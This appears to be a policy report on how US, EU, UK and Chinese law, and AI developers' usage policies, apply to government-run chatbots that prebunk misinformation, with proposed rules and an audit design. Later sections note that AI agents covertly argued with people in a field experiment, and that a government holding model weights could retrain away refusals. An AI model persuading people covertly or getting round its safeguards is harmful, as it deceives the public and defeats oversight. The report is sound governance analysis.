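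The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. The techniques must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

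A health ministry's chatbot could meet all of these conditions if it tricked people into refusing an important medicine. It probably would not meet them if it tricked people into thinking well of the health minister, because an opinion is not a decision and the harm it does is hard to measure.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It would not obviously protect a mother whose only vulnerability is worry about her son's asthma. The Act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could include a military propaganda tool.

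The duty to disclose an AI does not apply where the AI is already obvious. Under a separate rule for written material, a ministry that publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest must say that an AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An election office that met both conditions could publish AI-written articles without mentioning the AI.

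The Act classes a system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote. Its provider will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight, and a public body that uses it will have to assess its effect on fundamental rights. None of these duties requires political balance. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider says it is for, so a ministry could say that a chatbot that defends the government's record is meant to provide public information.

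The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities among the reasons changes were needed. Under these changes, the high-risk duties will not apply to the French presidential election in spring 2027.

### Britain's rules on impartial communication

Britain has no general AI law, but it has the most relevant rules on one-sidedness. The Civil Service Code, which a 2010 Act requires, says civil servants must be objective and impartial. Guidance for government press officers says official communication should be "objective and explanatory, not biased or polemical", and that nobody should be able to mistake it for party politics.

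Civil servants can still explain and defend ministers' policies. In April 2016, for example, the government lawfully spent about £9 million on a leaflet telling every household why it thought Britain should stay in the European Union.

The UK's Political Parties, Elections and Referendums Act 2000 bars public bodies from publishing arguments about a referendum question in the last 28 days before the vote, except in material that people specifically ask for. A chatbot could perhaps answer a voter's direct question during those weeks, but an unprompted warning about a rumour would be much harder to fit within the exception.

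Outside such periods, enforcement happens mostly inside the government. Senior officials can stop a campaign and civil servants can complain under the Code, but a citizen who merely thinks an official chatbot is biased cannot easily get a court to rule on it.

### China's duty to support the state

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The measures forbid content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Providers whose services could shape public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

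A 2024 technical standard set tests for these duties. Providers were to keep at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and check that it refused at least 95% of them. They also needed 500 questions that a model should answer, including some about China's political system, so that it could not refuse all political questions.

China's measures include provisions on accuracy too, but a provider can't defend forbidden content by showing that it is accurate. The American order on neutral AI also lets officials judge what counts as bias, but it covers government purchases, while China's rules determine what companies may offer the public.

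### The one-sided chatbot under each system

The housing ministry's chatbot is open about its sponsor and accurate in every answer, which is enough to satisfy most of these rules.

| Rule | Does it prevent the one-sidedness? |
|---|---|
| First Amendment | No, because the ministry is speaking for itself and silencing nobody |
| US spending ban | No, because users know the source and the answers concern official business |
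| Smith-Mundt Act | No, because a housing ministry is outside it |
| US order on neutral AI | Possibly, if the ministry bought the model, but citizens can't enforce it |
| EU ban on manipulation | Almost certainly not, without deception or significant harm |
| EU duty to disclose an AI | No, and the chatbot already complies |
| EU high-risk duties | No, though from December 2027 they would add checks if the chatbot was meant to influence votes |
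| British guidance | Probably, because a list that protects only the ministry is hard to call objective |
| Chinese measures | No, they favour it |

American authorities have already accepted official messages that leave out important facts. In 2004 the GAO found notable omissions in government flyers and adverts about changes to Medicare, but it did not consider the materials illegal propaganda.

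The closest thing to an American fairness rule is the Information Quality Act of 2000. Guidelines under it ask agencies to present information in an "accurate, clear, complete, and unbiased manner", and people affected by an error can request a correction. Such a request would be awkward if the chatbot had said nothing false and the complaint was about warnings it never gave. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that the Act gives people no legally enforceable right to have information corrected.

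The effect of changing the chatbot depends on the jurisdiction. If the ministry hid its role, the American version would become covert propaganda, even if its answers were accurate. If the ministry disclosed its role but the chatbot began to rebut true criticism, it would breach the British guidance more clearly, and it could break the European ban if people came to significant harm. The American spending ban might still not apply, because GAO's three categories don't include false statements that an agency openly makes about official business.

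## Rules for prebunking models that governments run

American and EU law would probably let a ministry run an accurate chatbot that refutes only its critics. Anyone who wants to prevent that has to ask for new rules or argue that governments shouldn't run prebunking models. As a compromise, governments could pay for the models and independent bodies could run them.

### Whether governments should run them at all

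The case for a ban rests on a conflict of interest. A ministry benefits when people doubt its critics, and if it runs the model, it also writes the system prompt, keeps the records and applies any rules. Even a government that behaves well will eventually hand the model and its audience to a successor that may misuse them.

The pandemic gave people reasons to worry about governments running prebunking models. In *Navigating distrust and competing priorities during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Florida interviewees from every sector complained that inconsistent, misleading and politicised messages had undermined trust. A participant from the legislature said lawmakers were "prohibited from asking our top public health official" questions during the crisis. If that is right, a government willing to silence its top health official could easily edit a model's prompt, and far fewer people would notice.

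A ban would also leave governments able to prebunk through articles. In the US election trial, AI-written articles worked about as well as a chatbot, and an election office can publish articles without running a model that talks to citizens. It is hard to decide what a ban should cover, because people will ask even a vaccine-booking assistant about rumours. A workable ban might let official assistants answer such questions briefly, with a link, but forbid them to bring up rumours themselves or argue with users.

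Supporters of independent bodies, such as universities or public health institutes, can also argue that a ministry is often the wrong messenger. *Inoculation hesitancy* found that people hesitate to accept inoculation from sources they don't trust. According to *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, which covers experiments in four EU countries, people with little trust in public institutions are less receptive to some of these messages. A ministry may therefore have the most trouble getting a hearing from the citizens it most wants to reach. Van der Linden and colleagues recommend that corrections come from trusted people, including religious and community leaders.

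A government can influence a body that runs a prebunking model without giving it orders if it can cancel the body's grant the next year. To be independent, the body would need several years of guaranteed funding and a board that ministers don't appoint. It would also have to name its funder in every conversation, or the government could use it to conceal its own role. However, voters would have no direct way to remove the people responsible if the body made serious mistakes.

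The best argument for letting governments run prebunking models themselves is speed. Fact-checkers examine claims one at a time, while anyone with an AI model can produce false ones in seconds. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 AI-made or AI-altered items that people in Britain saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact judged that 46 of them could cause or contribute to specific harms, such as social unrest or damage to health, and that the other 66 had little or no potential to do so. The case for a fast response therefore applies to only some falsehoods.

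In an epidemic, a health ministry may be the first to know that a batch of medicine is contaminated or that a hospital has closed. Before an election, the electoral commission can correct a false polling date at once, while an outside body would first have to ask the commission for the real date. In a war, a fake evacuation order could send families onto a road under fire, and the authorities may be the only ones who know which roads are safe.

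In wartime, governments also have the strongest motives to hide losses and the best excuse for secrecy. The argument from speed therefore works for information about shelters and evacuation routes, but not for claims about who is winning or who bombed a hospital. Similarly, a health ministry can say immediately where to get a vaccine, but it shouldn't rush to judge whether its own response was too slow.

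These positions can be combined. An authority could run a model that covers the rules it administers and emergency instructions, an independent body could handle open scientific questions, and no official model would defend ministers. That arrangement requires someone outside the government who can enforce the limits. In a country without independent courts or auditors, a ban is safer, though the government might ignore that too.

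### Nine rules

The table lists rules for models that governments run. Rules marked "Inference" follow from the trials and cases rather than from a particular published proposal.

| Rule | Failure it prevents | Main cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow remit | Using the model to win political arguments | Some falsehoods go unanswered | Inference |
| Published prompts, sources and target lists | Hidden steering | Helps people who want to evade the warnings | Researchers' proposal for prompts, inference for the rest |
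| Independent choice of targets | Accurate but one-sided warnings | Delay | Inference |
| No political profiling | Singling out critics | Weaker effect on distrustful people | Inference, contrary to one research recommendation |
| Consent and easy exit | Persuasion that people can't avoid | Few volunteers | Researchers' view for consent, inference for exit |
| Correction notices | Official errors that outlive the evidence | Embarrassment, perhaps some lost trust | Inference |
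| Retained logs with privacy protection | Nobody can establish what the model told people | A record of what citizens doubt | A developer's proposal for security uses, extended by inference |
| Expiry dates | Outdated warnings and permanent programmes | Useful warnings may lapse | Inference |
| Outside audit | A government marking its own work | Money, time and access | Researchers' proposal |

Under a narrow remit, the model could explain how to vote and state settled public health facts, but it could not discuss parties, candidates or disputed policies. It could say that measles spreads through the air, but not whether schools should exclude unvaccinated children. On questions that fall in between, such as whether closing schools slows the spread of flu, it could summarise the evidence without warning users against people who disagree. If someone spreads a lie about a minister, the minister's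 press office can still answer it in the minister's name.

A narrow remit doesn't prevent honest mistakes. The World Health Organization's announcement that COVID-19 was not airborne would have fallen within such a remit, so even a model that stays out of politics needs the other rules.

*Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons* (2026) sets out a detailed proposal for public bodies to publish their prompts in shared collections, with version numbers, licences and accountable moderators. Outsiders could then trace an answer to the version of the prompt that produced it and try to reproduce the answer. A prebunking model's lists of sources and targets need the same treatment, because even a neutral prompt will produce one-sided warnings if it works from a one-sided list.

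The amount of disclosure can depend on how much the model does. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), guidelines for officials who draft policy with AI, recommends more disclosure when a model contributes substance than when it corrects grammar. By that standard, a model that argues with citizens requires very full disclosure. The guidelines also treat openness as valuable only where control, rigour, accountability and fairness are already in place. Publishing a biased prompt makes the bias easier to find but does not remove it.

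To avoid spreading the rumours on its target list, the operator could delay publishing some of them and print a refutation beside each. Van der Linden and colleagues advise against repeating any falsehood without a more prominent correction.

Under independent selection, a ministry can propose targets, but separate selectors decide. Urgent warnings about voting rules are the exception, and the selectors could review those afterwards. The selectors should be free to add their own targets, such as falsehoods that flatter the government. Publishing rejected proposals after a delay would also help, because voters ought to know if a health ministry has repeatedly asked for warnings against accurate newspaper stories, even if the selectors refused every time.

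The rule against political profiling conflicts with a research recommendation. Drawing on the experiments in four EU countries, *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* suggests that institutions use what they know about how much different groups trust them to target and tailor their messages. They could focus on receptive groups or design messages for people who distrust them. The aim is reasonable, because a message that works on average can fail with the people who most need it.

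But to run a system that adjusts to people's distrust, a government has to identify who distrusts it. Officials could use the same information to pressure critics or exclude them. The benefit would probably also be small, since personal information adds little to a model's persuasiveness. A better option, from the same study, is to support communication between peers within distrustful groups and to train health professionals to correct vaccine misinformation when they talk to patients. A doctor can respond to a patient's doubts without the ministry learning about them. The model could still adapt to a user's language, polling district or relevant medical condition.

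Requiring consent limits a programme's reach because people don't think they need the lesson. In the studies reported in *Inoculation hesitancy*, participants rated their own ability to detect misinformation well above the average person's and believed they encountered it less often. If people think the lesson is for somebody else, a purely voluntary programme will mostly reach those who are already interested.

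Secret delivery would solve the recruitment problem but would be much worse. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of AI agents that covertly argued with people in a field experiment that was later abandoned, points out that such agents make it harder to tell ordinary conversation from engineered influence. A sensible compromise is to allow a single factual notice, such as the correct polling date, without consent, but to require a clear "yes" before the model starts a lesson or a debate. Saying "no" should end the matter and never affect access to a service.

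Correction notices, which are meant for cases in which the officials were wrong, will only partly work. Van der Linden and colleagues report that corrections usually reduce belief in a false claim without eliminating it, and that the old belief tends to return as people forget the correction. There is no reason to expect official errors to be an exception. One notice on a website is therefore not enough, and the model should repeat the correction whenever someone raises the subject, for at least as long as it gave the original warning.

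A government's prebunking model should say how sure the experts are and give absolute risks alongside relative ones, so that it needs fewer corrections later. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* argues that scientists who are uncertain have an ethical responsibility to tell the public, and that emphasising only a vaccine's benefits can undermine confidence when people's own experience seems to contradict the message. It also warns against presenting relative risks. A medicine that reduces a risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 "halves" it, which is accurate but sounds far more impressive than one case fewer in 10,000.

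Auditors need logs of what the model told people, as do the people who correct its mistakes. But a government could use the same logs to learn which citizens doubt it and about what. A separate body could hold the logs, remove names and account numbers, and delete them after a fixed period, perhaps a year. The ministry would receive totals but could not look up a person. Some risk remains, because an unusual question can identify whoever asked it. To reach people who received a mistaken warning without keeping a list of them, the operator could show the correction to everyone who opens the assistant.

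Expiry dates would apply to individual warnings and to the whole programme. A warning about a polling date should disappear once the polls close. One about a new disease might lapse after 30 days unless a named scientist rechecks the evidence and renews it. Requiring a new vote every few years to continue the programme would make legislators review what it has done. But opponents could then end a useful programme by doing nothing, much as the State Department's Global Engagement Center closed when Congress let its authority lapse.

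### An audit that crosses truth with the government's interest

The other rules depend on outside audits, which researchers have proposed for AI in general. *The Last Vote* (2025) recommends that independent statutory bodies audit language models, with public dashboards and annual reports. A prebunking model needs a more specific test, because an auditor who measured only discernment could approve a model that protects the government from true criticism.

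Suppose an auditor tests a health ministry's assistant with equal numbers of four kinds of claim:

- true and unfavourable to the government, such as an accurate report that its helpline gave out the wrong dose;
- false and unfavourable, such as a rumour that it hid deaths which never happened;
- true and favourable, such as a correct figure for rising vaccination rates;
- false and favourable, such as a boast that it has wiped out a disease that is still spreading.

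Some participants use the ministry's assistant and others use one that discusses something unrelated. Everyone then rates their belief in each claim on a seven-point scale. The table shows invented results. Each figure is the change in average belief among people who used the ministry's assistant, relative to the others.

| | Unfavourable to the government | Favourable to the government | Average |
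|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | −0.4 | 0 | −0.2 |
| False claims | −0.6 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Average | −0.5 | 0 | |

Belief in true claims fell by 0.2 on average and belief in false claims by 0.3, so discernment, the gap between the two, grew by 0.1. The model would therefore pass a test that measured only discernment. But belief in claims unfavourable to the government fell by 0.5 while belief in favourable ones did not change, a tilt of 0.5 toward the government. The tilt is five times as large as the improvement in discernment, and much of it comes from people believing accurate reports less.

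The auditor has to look directly at belief in true, unfavourable claims. Measuring discernment would not reveal a fall in that belief, even if it were measured separately for each side. Among unfavourable claims, belief in both true and false ones fell, but belief in the false ones fell further, so the gap grew by 0.2. AUC could rise for the same reason.

The tilt alone can also mislead auditors. If a second model lowered belief in false, unfavourable claims by 0.6 and changed nothing else, its discernment gap would grow by 0.3 and beliefs would tilt toward the government by 0.3, without any loss of belief in true claims. That tilt might be fair if nearly all the harmful rumours were hostile to the government, but unfair if the selectors had ignored equally harmful false claims that favoured it. Auditors should therefore publish all four changes and decide before the test how large a fall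 in belief in true, unfavourable claims they will accept.

Small effects require large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor needs about 1,570 people in each:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 1,570

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, or almost 6,300 per group. The 2026 trial of a briefing on persuasion techniques had about 150 people per group, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.32 or larger.

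If a model passes whenever the auditor finds no statistically significant fall in belief in true claims, a ministry can pass by paying for an audit too small to detect one. The rule should instead require evidence that any fall is smaller than the agreed limit. Under that rule, a small, imprecise study would not show that the model is safe.

An audit of this size would be too expensive to repeat after every change to the prompt. A full trial could instead be run once a year and after any major change, combined with automated checks that ask each new version the same few hundred questions. The checks would catch sudden changes in the model's answers, but measuring changes in belief would still require the trial with people. OpenAI makes a similar argument about security agencies, that traditional oversight becomes nearly impossible when small teams with paper-era methods have to review systems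 that work at machine speed. OpenAI sells such systems, so it has an interest in the conclusion that oversight needs more AI, but no team could read a million conversations by hand.

### What AI developers allow

A government that rents a model from a company also has to follow the company's terms. Those terms are strict about deception but allow a good deal of open, one-sided persuasion.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of late November 2026, bans false or misleading information about elections, fake accounts, and concealing who sponsors messages meant to sway public opinion. It also bans manipulative techniques that impair people's decisions. The US military's hidden campaign against the Sinovac vaccine would have broken several of these rules. But the policy would probably allow a housing ministry to run a chatbot that refuted only the ministry's critics, as long as it did so openly and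 accurately.

Two of Anthropic's other rules affect prebunking more directly. Customers may not use Claude to identify content for a government to censor. A ministry could presumably use it to find rumours to refute, but not to compile a list of posts for removal, although the monitoring would look much the same until the ministry acted on the results. A qualified person must also review advice about an individual's medical treatment, but not general health information. An assistant could explain how flu vaccines work, but a clinician would probably have to check its advice before it told a mother that her asthmatic son should have one.

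Until 2025 Anthropic limited political content much more broadly. It relaxed the limits after users complained that they blocked policy research and civic education. In an update to the policy, Anthropic said it would instead prohibit deceptive or disruptive uses and the targeting of voters. The election rules in the 2026 version don't mention voter targeting.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit manipulation, political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and profiling people by their personal traits. According to the company's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the ban on campaigning covers messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, as well as public campaign chatbots and the use of AI to decide which voter gets which message. The document doesn't mention government information campaigns. A ministry's defence of its rent cap seems to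 fall outside the ban unless the cap is on the ballot. But OpenAI also counts implied advocacy as campaigning, so the same defence might qualify if it attacked the opposition's record just before an election.

OpenAI is stricter about targeted persuasion than about persuasion in general. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, let a model write a candidate's persuasive speech to the general public, but required it to refuse to write posts that would stir up anti-government feeling among Britons aged 18 to 25 by playing on their economic worries (OpenAI, 2025). This supports the rule against political profiling, but a government that sent everyone the same one-sided message would not have broken OpenAI's rule on targeting.

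Some of OpenAI's promises, such as never using system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT, cover only its own products. The 2025 Model Spec encouraged but did not require other operators to follow the company's transparency principles. It also instructed models to keep an operator's prompt private by default. A ministry required to publish its prompt would therefore also need to mark it as public, or its assistant might refuse to discuss the published text.

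Anthropic and OpenAI can both relax their rules for governments. Anthropic can agree to different restrictions with a government customer if it judges the safeguards adequate, and its policy lists no restrictions that every such contract must keep. OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case, and any national security use requires its approval.

In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgement, and attempts to evade the law, elections or oversight. The list does not include persuading citizens, and neither do the three limits in the company's agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI gave in a public statement as domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The general ban on manipulation still applies unless OpenAI makes an exception, but little in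 these documents would stop an agency from openly defending its own record.

OpenAI has a respectable reason for restraint. It argues in its principles that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Few people would want a company to decide what a health ministry may say about vaccines. This makes it more important for legislatures to write the rules, because a developer that defers to them can't write the rules in their place.

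Models also don't always follow the published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84% on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 an average of 79% on OpenAI's, but GPT-4.1 did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Those models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the method shows that outsiders can test a model against a rule once the developer has published it, and they could test a ministry's assistant against its published remit in the same way.

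### When the government hosts the model

While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can look for misuse and cut off a customer. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users posed as Americans in posts opposing data centre construction. The users probably worked for a private Chinese company whose clients included provincial governments. OpenAI banned the accounts.

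A model's refusal to help doesn't necessarily stop a campaign. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* reports that hashtags linked to the campaign appeared on several platforms from late October 2025, though few people engaged with the posts. OpenAI could follow some of this because the same person asked ChatGPT to edit status reports about covert operations. If the person had used a model on a government server, OpenAI would not have seen the plan or the reports.

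In April 2026, during a dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic told a court that once the Pentagon deploys Claude, the company can't see how the Pentagon uses it and has no technical control over it or "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company was trying to show that it could not sabotage military systems, so it had a reason to stress its lack of control. But a company that can't see or control how a government uses its model also can't detect or stop propaganda made with it.

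Before delivering a model to a government, a developer can refuse the contract, write limits into it, and train the model to decline certain requests. That training stays with the model, but a government that holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could train it further and weaken those refusals. After delivery, the developer can withhold new versions, but it can enforce the contract only if it learns of a violation, perhaps from a whistleblower or a journalist.

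OpenAI suggests that high-risk deployments may need audit logs and misuse classifiers (programs that flag suspicious use). These could work on a government's servers too, but if only the ministry receives the alerts, it will be checking itself. The logs and alerts should go to the outside auditor, who also needs access to the servers to confirm that the ministry is using the prompt it published.

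A company that refuses a government's demands can lose government contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and when negotiations failed, it declared the company a supply-chain risk. A San Francisco judge found one such designation unlawful in August 2026 (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In September, a federal appeals court upheld another, which keeps Anthropic out of military contracts (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

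An accurate, openly official and one-sided prebunking chatbot is probably lawful in the United States, so a developer that agreed to let the government use its model for "all lawful purposes" would have no contractual ground to object to one. A government can also avoid negotiating with a developer by downloading an open model. Rules that bind the government itself would apply in both cases.
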